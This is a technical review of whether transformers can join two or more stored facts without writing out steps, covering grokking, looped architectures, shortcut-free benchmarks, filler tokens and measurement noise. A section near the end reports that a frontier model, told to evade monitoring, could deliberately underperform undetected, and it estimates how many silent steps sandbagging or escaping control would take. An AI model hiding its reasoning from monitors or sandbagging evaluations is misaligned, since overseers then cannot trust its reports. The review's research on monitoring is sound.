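The researchers tried nine formats for the extra text about exposed people. Some used ordinary sentences and others used triples, which list an entity, a relation, and a value. Some also named the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." These are the scores for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters:

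| Extra text about exposed people | Two-hop, exposed | Two-hop, withheld | One-hop, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Composed sentences, friend unnamed | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Composed sentences, friend named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Composed triples, friend unnamed | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Composed triples, friend named | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Composed triples, both versions | 69% | 1% | 48% |
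| Composed sentences, both versions | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Composed sentences and triples, both versions | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All of the above | 71% | 1% | 80% |

No format raised the two-hop score for withheld people above 2%, which Karmim and colleagues count as chance. They don't derive this figure, but it is plausible. Each person has a friend and an enemy with eight facts each, which makes 16 two-hop questions. The answer to four of these is another person, and a random guess among the 50,000 people in that half would be right 0.002% of the time. The few correct answers therefore probably come from attributes with few possible values, such as a person's major.

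Even when the model answered both one-hop parts of a question about a withheld person correctly, it never got the two-hop answer right, so missing facts don't explain the failure. When single facts were written as triples, the model answered 97% of one-hop questions about withheld people correctly. Most of the other formats lowered this score, probably because composed text filled 70% of each training batch and left less room for biographies. A Llama-style model of the same size scored 78% on two-hop questions about exposed people and also stayed at or below 2% for withheld people.

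Composed text that named the friend did not help on its own, even for exposed people. Naming her reduces the task to one hop, as chain of thought does, so this text doesn't train the model to find the friend without writing her name.

The 76% score for exposed people may not reflect much composition either. The composed text covered everyone in the exposed group, including the people the researchers left out of fine-tuning. A model could have memorized in pretraining, as a single fact, that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, and later recalled it. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% throughout, which also suggests that the models had not learned a lookup they could repeat.

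### A circuit that appears long after memorization

The earlier paper *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested models on composed facts absent from their training data. The researchers built a random network of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts linking it to others. They withheld 5% of the 40,000 facts from all composed examples, so the model saw these facts only on their own. They trained the model on composed examples made from some pairs of the remaining facts and tested it on other pairs.

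The model, an eight-layer transformer like GPT-2, fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it never answered more than 9.2% of the new pairs correctly. The researchers kept training it, and after about 50 times as many steps it answered almost all of them correctly. This delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing is called grokking.

Wang and colleagues then traced how the trained model answered. Its lower layers look up the first fact and represent the bridge entity at layer 5. The upper layers combine it with the second relation to find the answer. The bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 when grokking began, so grokking mainly changed the second lookup.

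They explain the change by how much a model has to store. In the run above, the training data had 7.2 composed facts for every familiar single fact, or 273,600 in all. A model that memorizes everything stores 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 facts. A model that joins facts needs the 40,000 single facts in its lower layers and a second copy of the 38,000 familiar ones in its upper layers, or 78,000 in total, about a quarter as many. Training favors the solution that stores fewer facts, partly through weight decay, which penalizes large parameters.

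This explanation predicts that a higher ratio of composed to single facts will lead to earlier generalization, and the results matched. At a ratio of 18, the model correctly answered 96.7% of new pairs before it had finished fitting the training data. But each familiar fact can be followed by about 19 others in this network of facts, so the training data at that ratio included about 95% of all possible pairs. Making the network of facts larger at a fixed ratio did not speed up generalization relative to memorization.

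In the biographies, the ratio of composed to single facts is only 2, since each exposed person has 16 composed facts and eight single ones. Joining facts would save a model little, because memorizing everything takes 24 facts per person and the two-copy method takes 16. Karmim and colleagues argue that filling 70% of each batch with composed text made their setting favorable to composition, but this repeats the same composed facts more often without adding new ones. The saving may have been too small for their models to learn a general method.

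Wang and colleagues' model still scored zero on pairs of withheld facts after two million training steps. No composed example had used these facts as a second step, so training did not push the model to copy them into its upper layers.

Results from a different task support this explanation. When the model had to compare two entities, for example by age, it also succeeded on withheld facts. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the model can do both in its lower layers and needs only one copy of each fact.

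### Why the second fact matters more

Wang and colleagues' test withheld both facts at once. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same ratio of 7.2, but also withheld each fact separately. A standard transformer eventually answered all the questions where neither fact was withheld, and over 80% of those where only the first was. When the second fact was withheld, its score stayed near zero, whether or not the first was withheld too.

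This restriction applies to facts rather than entities. Each entity in this network has about 19 familiar facts for every withheld one, so the bridge entity in a failed question will usually have served as a bridge in training. The model can use that entity's other facts for the second hop, but not the withheld one.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, showed that a fact's position also matters. When they removed certain facts from the second position in every composed training example but kept them in the first, the model failed on questions that used those facts second. Its performance on other questions did not change.

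Training on single facts mainly teaches a model's upper layers to turn a finished answer into output, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the two-hop failure to this. When the model is asked where Hay was born, layer 5 already holds the city, but when it is asked where Russ's spouse was born, layer 5 has only identified Hay, so the upper layers must still look up the city.

They tested this by blocking attention in layers 6 to 8. Cutting the path from the relation back to the entity hardly affected accuracy on one-hop questions. On two-hop questions, accuracy fell almost to zero when they cut the path from the second relation back to the bridge entity. In a separate test, a linear formula predicted the final output from layer 5 almost perfectly for one-hop questions, but much less well for two-hop questions. Both results support the explanation.

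The researchers then collected the model's internal representations of entities and relations, fed them directly into layer 6, and trained the upper layers to produce the answers to the withheld facts, something those layers had not been trained to do. They used no composed examples of those facts. The extra training took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original training, and greatly improved scores on questions with a withheld second fact.

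### Running the same layers twice

A more general fix lets the model use the same stored facts for both lookups. A looped transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, then passes the result through the same layers again. Facts stored in these layers are therefore available in both passes. Zhang and colleagues call this recurrent-style training, and in their version the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four.

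With no extra training data, the looped model correctly answered 97% of questions where only the second fact was withheld and 84% where both were. An appendix gives 60% for two withheld facts. Models with more layers did better, which may account for the difference.

Sharing parameters also made the bridge entity's representation more like that of an entity named in the input. The researchers compared the bridge entity's representation at layer 5 with the same entity's representation at layer 1 when the model read its name directly. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

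The repair also worked on real facts from Wikidata, a public database, where a looped GPT-2-style model scored 79% with a withheld second fact and 66% with two withheld facts. But Zhang and colleagues had to choose an unusually well-connected part of the database to reach a ratio of 7.2. They put the minimum for grokking at about 5.4 and cite a ratio of 0.5 for the facts behind one popular set of Wikipedia questions. Models trained on ordinary text may therefore see far too few composed facts to learn this way.

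Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues independently found the same benefit in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026). Their looped models learned to join withheld facts, taking about 2,000 epochs (rounds of the training data) with four passes through the layers and about 7,000 with two. An eight-layer standard transformer that used as much computation as the two-pass model never learned to do this. Some looped models also answered questions with more hops than they had practiced when given extra passes at test time, although too many passes made the answers worse. Success on these longer questions is stronger evidence of a reusable operation than success on two-hop questions alone.

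*DiscoLoop* (2026) found that a plain looped model still made many mistakes with withheld facts, even though it had found the bridge entity before the second pass. The paper addresses this by making the bridge entity's representation more like the one the model uses when it reads a name.

Zhang and Chen (2026) ran a harder test in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They built two separate networks of 500 entities and gave composed examples for only one, so every entity in the other was withheld, as in the biographies. The ratio of composed sentences to single facts in the exposed network was also low, at two to one. A plain looped model, an eight-layer transformer, and the DiscoLoop design all scored at most 1.2% on the withheld network, and doubling the number of composed sentences didn't change the outcome.

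Zhang and Chen did better with a new looped design that turns the bridge entity back into its input form before the second pass. One version finished training with 96% to 100% accuracy on the withheld network. When they passed on the model's raw internal representation instead, accuracy never rose above 3%, even though the model had found the right bridge entity at least 99.9% of the time. Shi found the same kind of mismatch in pretrained models.

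However, these high scores came from training the model to predict only the answer, as most of the studies in this section do. When Zhang and Chen trained the same model to predict every token, as language models do, its accuracy on the withheld network peaked at 78% on average over six runs and then fell to 49%. The final scores ranged from 14% to 86%. The model still answered every one-hop question about that network correctly, and it usually still found the bridge entity. It lost accuracy at the second lookup, and the researchers don't know exactly why.

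### Changing the data instead of the architecture

A standard transformer can also learn to combine withheld facts if those facts appear in the right position in its training data. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) repeated each individual fact with a meaningless placeholder in front. This shifted the fact's entity and relation one position later, putting the relation where the second relation appears in a two-hop question. The placeholder examples contained no composed facts.

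In a small network of 200 entities and 20 relations, the model eventually answered all the questions about pairs of withheld facts. It succeeded only partly when some of the withheld facts lacked placeholder versions. It failed when the withheld facts had placeholder versions but the familiar facts did not. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the familiar facts connect the placeholder format to the composed examples. Without any composed examples, the model failed even on pairs of familiar facts.

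This shows that withheld facts don't need composed examples of their own, but each one may still need to appear in the right position. The result is less certain for larger networks. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy rose later and was still below 100% when training ended.

Lin and colleagues removed all composed examples and added an "identity bridge", a set of training examples that map each bridge entity to itself. The training data then included the facts that a leads to b, that b leads to c, and that b is b. Models trained on this data answered two-hop questions almost perfectly when there was one relation for each hop.

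They explain the result with a simplified model that adds up a score from each input token. For a question with subject a and relations r₁ and r₂, the score of a possible answer y is

W(a, y) + W(r₁, y) + W(r₂, y),

where W is a table of learned numbers. The single facts teach the row for a to favor b, and the row for b to favor c. The identity examples teach the row for b to favor b as well, so this row now favors both b and c. Gradient descent tends to find tables whose rows share a few patterns. The row for a therefore picks up the same pattern and begins to favor c too. In this simplified setting, Lin and colleagues proved, under a technical assumption, that the correct answer wins with the identity examples and loses without them.

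As they acknowledge, this is a shortcut from a to c rather than two lookups. It works because each subject has only one possible two-hop answer. With nine relations for the first hop, a subject has several possible answers, and a direct link from the subject isn't enough to pick the right one. Accuracy fell steadily as they added relations, although stronger weight decay or smaller initial parameters restored much of it. Venuto and Venuto tried a similar method with 20 relations at both hops, and accuracy stayed at zero.

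Pretrained models also don't seem to lack the identity bridge. Lin and colleagues found that OLMo 2 could already repeat bridge entities reliably. Llama 3 8B presumably can too, but it still failed to combine the facts about marriages and birthplaces in the previous section.

### Is composition learned per entity or as a general operation?

The studies disagree partly because they withheld different things:

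| Study | Withheld from composed examples | What generalized | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karmim and colleagues | Half of the people, in every role | New questions about exposed people | Any question about withheld people |
| Wang and colleagues | 5% of facts | New pairs of familiar facts | Pairs of withheld facts |
| Zhang and colleagues, standard model | 5% of facts | Withheld first fact with familiar second fact | Any withheld second fact |
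| Zhang and colleagues, looped model | 5% of facts | All combinations, at 84% or better | Some pairs of withheld facts |
| Lin and colleagues | All composed facts | Questions with one relation per hop | Many questions with more first-hop relations |

Karmim et al. conclude that models learn associations about particular people from composed text rather than a reusable method. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. conclude that a standard transformer does learn a general method but can apply it only to facts available in its upper layers.

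The second view fits the evidence better. A model that had only stored associations would not answer hundreds of thousands of new pairs, or join a withheld first fact to a familiar second one. The placeholder experiment also shows that a model can apply the method to facts that no composed example contains. But a standard transformer learns piece by piece which facts it can use as a second step.

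Karmim and colleagues' results are compatible with both views. Withheld people have only withheld friends, so every question about them has a withheld second fact, and Zhang and colleagues' standard model also fails on such questions. Giving some withheld people an exposed friend would distinguish between the views. Models should then answer correctly where that friend was born if they learn a general method, but fail if they learn only associations about particular people.

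The test would also need more kinds of relationships. If each person has f links to other people and six attributes, there are f + 6 single facts and f(f + 6) composed ones per person, so the ratio of composed to single facts is f. Reaching the minimum ratio of about 5.4 would take at least six links per person, instead of two (a friend and an enemy).

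## Where large models get past chance without writing out steps

Small transformers learned to join stored facts only with the right data or architecture, and GPT-4o failed to join two facts that Balesni and colleagues had invented. Newer large models do much better on real facts. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested several of them on questions they had to answer immediately, without writing out steps. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, and Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

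### How the test works

In one question, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The bridge entity is the number 86, and the answer is radon. Greenblatt built most of the questions this way. The first hop is a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an age at death, an atomic number, or a state's seats in the House of Representatives. That number is then inserted into a template for the second hop, such as the state that joined the union in that position or the winner of a Nobel Prize in 1900 plus that number. A third hop might be the state's flower or the winner's year of birth.

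Greenblatt chose odd combinations so that a model would be unlikely to have memorized them. He also avoided descriptions that work almost like names. For example, texts so often call Andrew Johnson the 17th US president that a question about the 17th president's birthday is close to a one-hop question.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the control. It got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing facts explain very few of its failures without written steps. In that condition, it did worse than the older Opus 4.

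To prevent chain of thought, Greenblatt required each reply to begin with the answer and marked anything else wrong. This was harder to enforce with Gemini 3 Pro, which has no setting to turn reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the opening of its reply, showed it 20 solved examples (which made it reason less often), and counted a reply as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and OpenRouter may sometimes have left out reasoning that Gemini wrote.

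Greenblatt thought there was a bit under a 10% chance that hidden written reasoning, or something like it, had greatly inflated Gemini's scores. Gemini stayed near chance on four-hop questions, which such reasoning should have made easy. Removing a 20-token limit on the reply also made little difference. The unusual setup might even have lowered the scores.

### The chance level without a list of candidates

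Greenblatt's prompts list no candidate answers, so chance is far below the birth-year test's 33.3%. Guessing at random would be right 0.8% of the time (1/118) for elements and 2% of the time for states. Guessing only typical values would do better. For example, if every age at death from 60 to 90 were equally likely, guessing among the 31 elements with those atomic numbers would be right 3.2% of the time.

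Greenblatt wrote the templates so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. With chance set at 5%, a generous level, the usual correction for lucky guesses lowers Gemini's 60% only to 58%. Opus 4's 7% on three-hop questions falls to about 2%, which is weak evidence of any three-hop ability. Its 31% on two-hop questions falls to 27%, close to the 8B Transformers' score, which falls from 50% to 25% because their chance level was higher. The raw scores therefore differ mainly because the chance levels differ, although the 8B models had an easier task, with both facts in the prompt.

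### Shortcuts

When the chance level is low, blind guessing can't explain a high score, but shortcuts still can, such as a direct link between the first entity and an answer that often appears with it in text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* gives the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted that year's Games. A model would give the right answer without using either fact if it associated Johansson with the United States or tended to write "United States" after "the country of".

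In their 2024 paper, Yang, Kassner and colleagues checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used to study the compositionality gap. For 85% of them, the first entity and the answer appeared together at least once in Dolma, a public collection of training text. A correct answer to one of these questions is therefore poor evidence of two-hop reasoning, though this doesn't prove that models used shortcuts on them.

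Their own test, SOCRATES, uses pairs of facts from Wikidata. They discarded every question whose first entity and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the models' mostly private training data. This left 7,232 questions. For each model, they then removed the questions it could still answer with the first entity blanked out, as in "In the year the person was born", and those where it wrote down the bridge entity or listed several answers. They scored the model only on questions where it knew both facts.

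These precautions made a large difference. On a similar set of questions without them, average scores were about three times as high.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score on SOCRATES, 8.4%, but that score mostly reflects questions whose bridge entity is a year, which make up 96% of the dataset (6,975 of 7,232). On those questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.7% and GPT-4o scored 5.7%. When the bridge entity was a country, they scored 82.6% and 84.5%. The researchers suspect that models do better with countries because their training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined.

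Most of Greenblatt's bridge entities are numbers too, so 60% is strikingly high compared with the scores for years. But the comparison is rough, because Greenblatt didn't search training text for shortcuts. Tesla and radon probably have no useful association in a model's weights, but some of the other questions are more likely to allow a shortcut. One asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union, and an encyclopedia article about a state usually gives both its motto and its place in that order. A search like the one used for SOCRATES would probably have removed this question.

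The choice of facts also affects how models compare. On a subset that Greenblatt expected to be more familiar to the models, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, narrowing the gap between them from 29 percentage points to 1.

### Why counting to 300 helps

The scores of 60% and 31% come from prompts in which Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Such filler tokens contain no information about the answer, but they raised most of the scores considerably:

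| Model | Hops | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that filler raised Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. Studies of models released before 2024 had found no such benefit.

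Filler gives a transformer more positions where it can hold intermediate results, but no more layers. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined what happens at these positions in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks uses two-hop questions, such as what the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana is. Filler raised accuracy on this task from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2. With 637 questions, DeepSeek's gain is more than three standard errors. Chance accuracy is higher than in Greenblatt's test because there are only 26 letters and some are more common in place names.

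Researchers used the logit lens to read the models' internal states on a related task, adding two recalled numbers such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In DeepSeek V3, the first number became readable in the early filler tokens, the second in later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

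To test whether the model uses the information it holds at the filler tokens, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal data at those positions from one question into another. On questions that add a given number to one recalled fact, the answer to the question they had copied from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

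This filler differs from the Wikipedia text in the birth-year test, which lowered the 8B Transformers' scores. That text had its own content, and the facts were scattered through it. Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped only when it was placed between the question and the answer, and that scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones.

### Recalling two facts side by side

Adding two facts is easier than following a chain, because a model can recall both at the same time. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without chain of thought. One of his test questions was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

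Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model has to compute the sum before it can look up the element. Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts. Gemini was right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it.

Greenblatt found the same pattern on larger sets of such questions. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right but only 7.3% of the elements, and Gemini got 89.0% of the sums and 36.0% of the elements. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' small transformer could compare two withheld facts but not chain them.

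Chains are also much easier when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of the physics laureates by year, and repeated the tables and the question. The model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Of these tests, this one is the most similar to the birth-year test, because the model only has to match entries in the text.

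### GPT-6 Astra

Scores rose again with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 new questions and asked Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each question at least 20 times. Subramani instructed both models to give the answer on the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

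Four of the questions form a series. The shortest takes the airport that serves Belgrade and the inventor it honors, counts the letters in the inventor's surname, and asks for the element with that atomic number. The others describe Belgrade instead of naming it, which adds hops at the start:

| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
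| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that guessed among the six elements matching those lengths would be right about 17% of the time. Astra's 20% on the longest version is therefore no evidence that it completed the chain, but 62% and 70% are far above chance. Asking one question 50 times also measures how consistently a model answers that question, not how many similar questions it could answer. Subramani describes the test as unsystematic.

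*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that, on a larger sample of 1,000 questions from a lookup task, Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten hops. The post groups this task with tests of abstract reasoning rather than knowledge.

Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that the model uses "recurrent depth", which means running the same layers more than once, like the looped models in the previous section. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose small looped transformer could use the same stored facts for both lookups.

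According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the result to the model's greater intelligence rather than to recurrence. Subramani finds this unsatisfying because some specific mechanism must allow the extra lookups. Settling the question would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with looping and one without.

### Why this matters for monitoring

Latent reasoning can make a model harder to monitor through its written reasoning, because the text may leave out steps the model took. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, which is a different skill from joining facts silently.

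Researchers can only guess how many silent steps would be dangerous. Subramani guesses that simple deliberate underperformance would take up to about three hops and that escaping human control would take many more.

Monitors with access to a model's internal states may still be able to follow reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at the filler tokens and had another language model interpret the results. They recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, without training or an answer key. However, their tasks split cleanly into a few known steps, and a model's reasoning might be much harder to read when it is planning something complicated.

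### What the large models show about small ones

These results show that language models can get past chance on two-hop questions without writing out steps, but not what the birth-year models lack. Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4, and Astra differ from Allen-Zhu's models in size, training text, and later training, and Astra apparently differs in architecture too. Most of the questions also rely on stored facts, whereas the birth-year test supplies them.

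The open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 do well on latent two-hop questions without reinforcement learning for chain of thought, so that training isn't necessary. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, less than five times as many as Allen-Zhu's largest models, but its 671 billion total parameters give it far more room to store facts.

Size alone seems to have helped little in earlier models. On SOCRATES, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by only 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Training data may matter more. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two to four hops. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers grew linearly.

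The most direct evidence about a small base model on real facts comes from OLMo 7B. Because its training text is public, Yang, Kassner and colleagues could confirm that the first entity and the answer had never appeared together in any sequence the model saw. They tested 557 pretraining checkpoints and found 110 questions where the model knew both facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first, as expected if it was joining them. One question asked for the national anthem of the country where a certain Philippine university is located. The count is generous, since one correct answer at any checkpoint was enough, but it suggests that a model about the same size as Allen-Zhu's largest can occasionally join two stored facts without a shortcut.

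## What a score at chance does to the measurement of reasoning

Researchers often choose between two model designs by training a small version of each and comparing their benchmark scores. Allen-Zhu argues that this can't work for reasoning if neither model can join two facts. When a test is too hard for every model, the scores bunch at the minimum and hide real differences. This is called a floor effect. He thinks the near-chance birth-year scores of small web-trained models reflect a floor effect, and that it affects their other benchmark scores too.

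The argument goes like this:

1. Advanced reasoning requires joining at least two facts.
2. Small models trained on web text guess when they have to join two facts.
3. Differences between these models' benchmark scores therefore don't reflect advanced reasoning.

In the 2026 paper, Allen-Zhu warns that when two designs score within a point of each other, the right conclusion is often that "this experiment cannot tell them apart", not that they are equally good.

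### Does the argument hold?

A model using chain of thought could solve a long problem without any latent two-hop skill. Allen-Zhu gives the example of a model that takes four silent steps for each of eight written ones, for a total of 32. A model that can take only one silent step at a time could do the same by writing 32 steps. Latent skill would then affect how much the model has to write, but not whether it can reach the answer.

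This objection matters less for the benchmarks he has in mind. On most of them, including MMLU, a model rates a few given answers without writing out any steps, so it has to make both hops of a two-hop question silently. The argument is much weaker for math benchmarks on which models write out full solutions.

It also covers only chains. In earlier experiments, comparing or adding two separately recalled facts was much easier for models than following a link from one fact to another. A model that guesses on the birth-year test might still answer comparison or addition questions.

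The claim that the models guess applies only to direct questions asked with a particular prompt. Small public base models could follow links in short programs but couldn't reliably follow them in English, so a model might use the skill on one benchmark and not on another. The claim is also false for the 8B Transformers, which scored about 50% without filler, so differences between their benchmark scores could reflect some two-hop reasoning.

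BABILong shows how hard it is to interpret a difference in benchmark scores. Adding Canon layers to a Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens raised its average on the benchmark's tasks from 36.0% to 45.3%, although both versions were near chance on two-hop birth-year questions. Three of the five tasks need only one fact, so better retrieval could explain much of the gain. But scores rose in 19 of 20 comparisons across the five tasks and four combinations of model size and training length, including on tasks that need two or three facts. So the gain might involve some reasoning, or just better guesses about which place to name.

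The warning about similar scores has better support. Jin and colleagues tested two OLMo checkpoints that both failed at two-line chains when asked directly. After the same LoRA training, one could follow chains more than twice as long as the other could, a difference that a direct test would have missed.

Allen-Zhu's own example is Canon layers, which gave Transformers no clear benefit on standard benchmarks when models with 1.3B parameters were trained on 100B tokens. He later compared eight pairs of Transformers that were trained on at least ten times as much text and differed only in the Canon recipe. The Canon version had the higher average in all eight pairs. If the layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, so the earlier null result was misleading. The later runs also used better text, so he can't say whether the quantity or the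 quality of the data made the difference visible.

However, even the small runs scored well above chance on most of those benchmarks, so the floor can't explain why the benefit didn't show up, though random variation can. Researchers can reduce random variation with more questions and training runs, but neither will help if no model has any of the skill.

### How many questions it takes to see a small difference

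Suppose one model follows the link on 2% of birth-year questions and another on 4%, and both guess on the rest. The second is twice as good. By the earlier formula for lucky guesses, they would score 34.7% and 36.0% on average with three candidates. On 1,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference between them is

√[(0.347 × 0.653 + 0.360 × 0.640)/1,000] ≈ 2.1 points.

The real difference is 1.3 points. The worse model would come out ahead about a quarter of the time.

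A tester would need about 10,000 questions per model for the expected difference to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of the threshold half the time. To detect the difference four times out of five, the tester would need about 20,000 questions per model.

Lucky guesses cause most of this noise, so a lower chance level helps a great deal:

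| Candidates | Score of the 2% model | Score of the 4% model | Questions needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.7% | 36.0% | about 9,900 |
| 20 | 6.9% | 8.8% | about 1,500 |
| Too many to guess from | 2.0% | 4.0% | about 560 |

The last column again gives the number of questions at which the expected difference reaches 1.96 standard errors. A birth-year test with twenty stated years would therefore need less than a sixth as many questions, provided the models still solved 2% and 4% of them. They might not, because the extra people would act as distractors, so a tester has to weigh a lower chance level against a harder task.

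If both models solve exactly 0% of the questions, adding more questions won't reveal a difference between them. The birth-year scores can't distinguish a solve rate of 0% from one of 1% or 2%.

### Differences between training runs

Asking more questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Allen-Zhu trained the same Llama-style model, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training data, using eight random seeds, which set its initial parameters and the order of its training data. Scores varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by 9 points on FDA, which asks for details from a document. They varied by 1 to 3 points on most other standard benchmarks. The variation remained substantial when he kept the data order fixed and changed only the initial parameters.

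If the best and worst of the eight runs differ by 9 points, and the scores follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 9/2.85 ≈ 3.2 points. When a researcher trains one model of each design, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2√2 ≈ 4.5 points. The researcher would have to train about twenty models of each design for a real difference of 2 points to reach 1.96 standard errors.

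Allen-Zhu estimates that training takes about 5,200 GPU-hours per billion parameters per trillion tokens. At that rate, those forty runs, each training a 1.3B-parameter model on 100B tokens, would take about 27,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly two thirds of the compute needed to train a single 8B-parameter model on 1T tokens.

Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, varied little between seeds, as did perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But a measure can be steady without tracking reasoning ability. Allen-Zhu notes that Mamba models often reach a lower (better) perplexity early in training yet do badly at complex reasoning.

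### Depo

Allen-Zhu's remedy is to train small models on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, and to see which design learns the skill fastest. He calls his five tasks a synthetic playground. Brevo has models trace many dependencies at once, Capo measures how many facts they can store, Mano tests mental arithmetic, and Lano tests grammar with nested rules. Depo, the closest to the birth-year test, measures how many links a model can follow without writing anything down.

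Each Depo problem is a closed loop of nodes, presented as shuffled pairs. A loop of five could look like this:

```
C D   A B   E A   B C   D E
```

In a loop of five nodes, A leads to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E back to A. A question gives a node and a number of links, and the answer is the node that many links away. Two links from A is C, and four links from A is E. The loops in the task have up to 375 nodes, and the questions ask for up to 8 links in one version (Depo1) and up to 16 in the other (Depo2). Depo2 has smaller loops, but each node's name takes up five to seven tokens. Tests use the largest loops, which have at least 75 nodes in either version, so a random guess is almost never right.

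Depo differs from the birth-year test mainly in how the model is trained. A model taking the birth-year test must have learned the skill from web text, whereas a Depo model trains only on newly generated Depo problems. These include many small loops and questions with only a few links, so the model can learn the easy cases first. Allen-Zhu thinks web text lacks such intermediate steps. He warns that a model trained on one-hop and three-hop examples but no two-hop ones may learn three hops only after very long training, and at an unpredictable time.

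The models have up to about 100 million parameters but get a lot of practice. Each run covers roughly 23 to 39 billion tokens.

The differences between designs are large. On Depo1, a Llama-style Transformer trained on questions of up to eight links scored near zero even on four-link questions. With Canon layers, it scored over 50% on eight-link questions. On Depo2, the plain Transformer failed completely, and the version with Canon layers was highly accurate on 16-link questions.

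Linear models did much worse, even with Canon layers. They gave meaningful results only when Allen-Zhu limited the questions to four links, and on Depo2 they struggled to reach 99% accuracy even with one or two links. He attributes this to small errors in storing and retrieving the pairs, which add up over a chain. If a model followed each link correctly 95% of the time and the errors were independent, it would answer 0.95² ≈ 90% of two-link questions correctly but only 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 44% of 16-link questions.

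In some runs, Transformers with and without Canon layers learned to answer one-hop questions equally fast and differed only on longer chains, so a one-hop test would have shown no difference between them.

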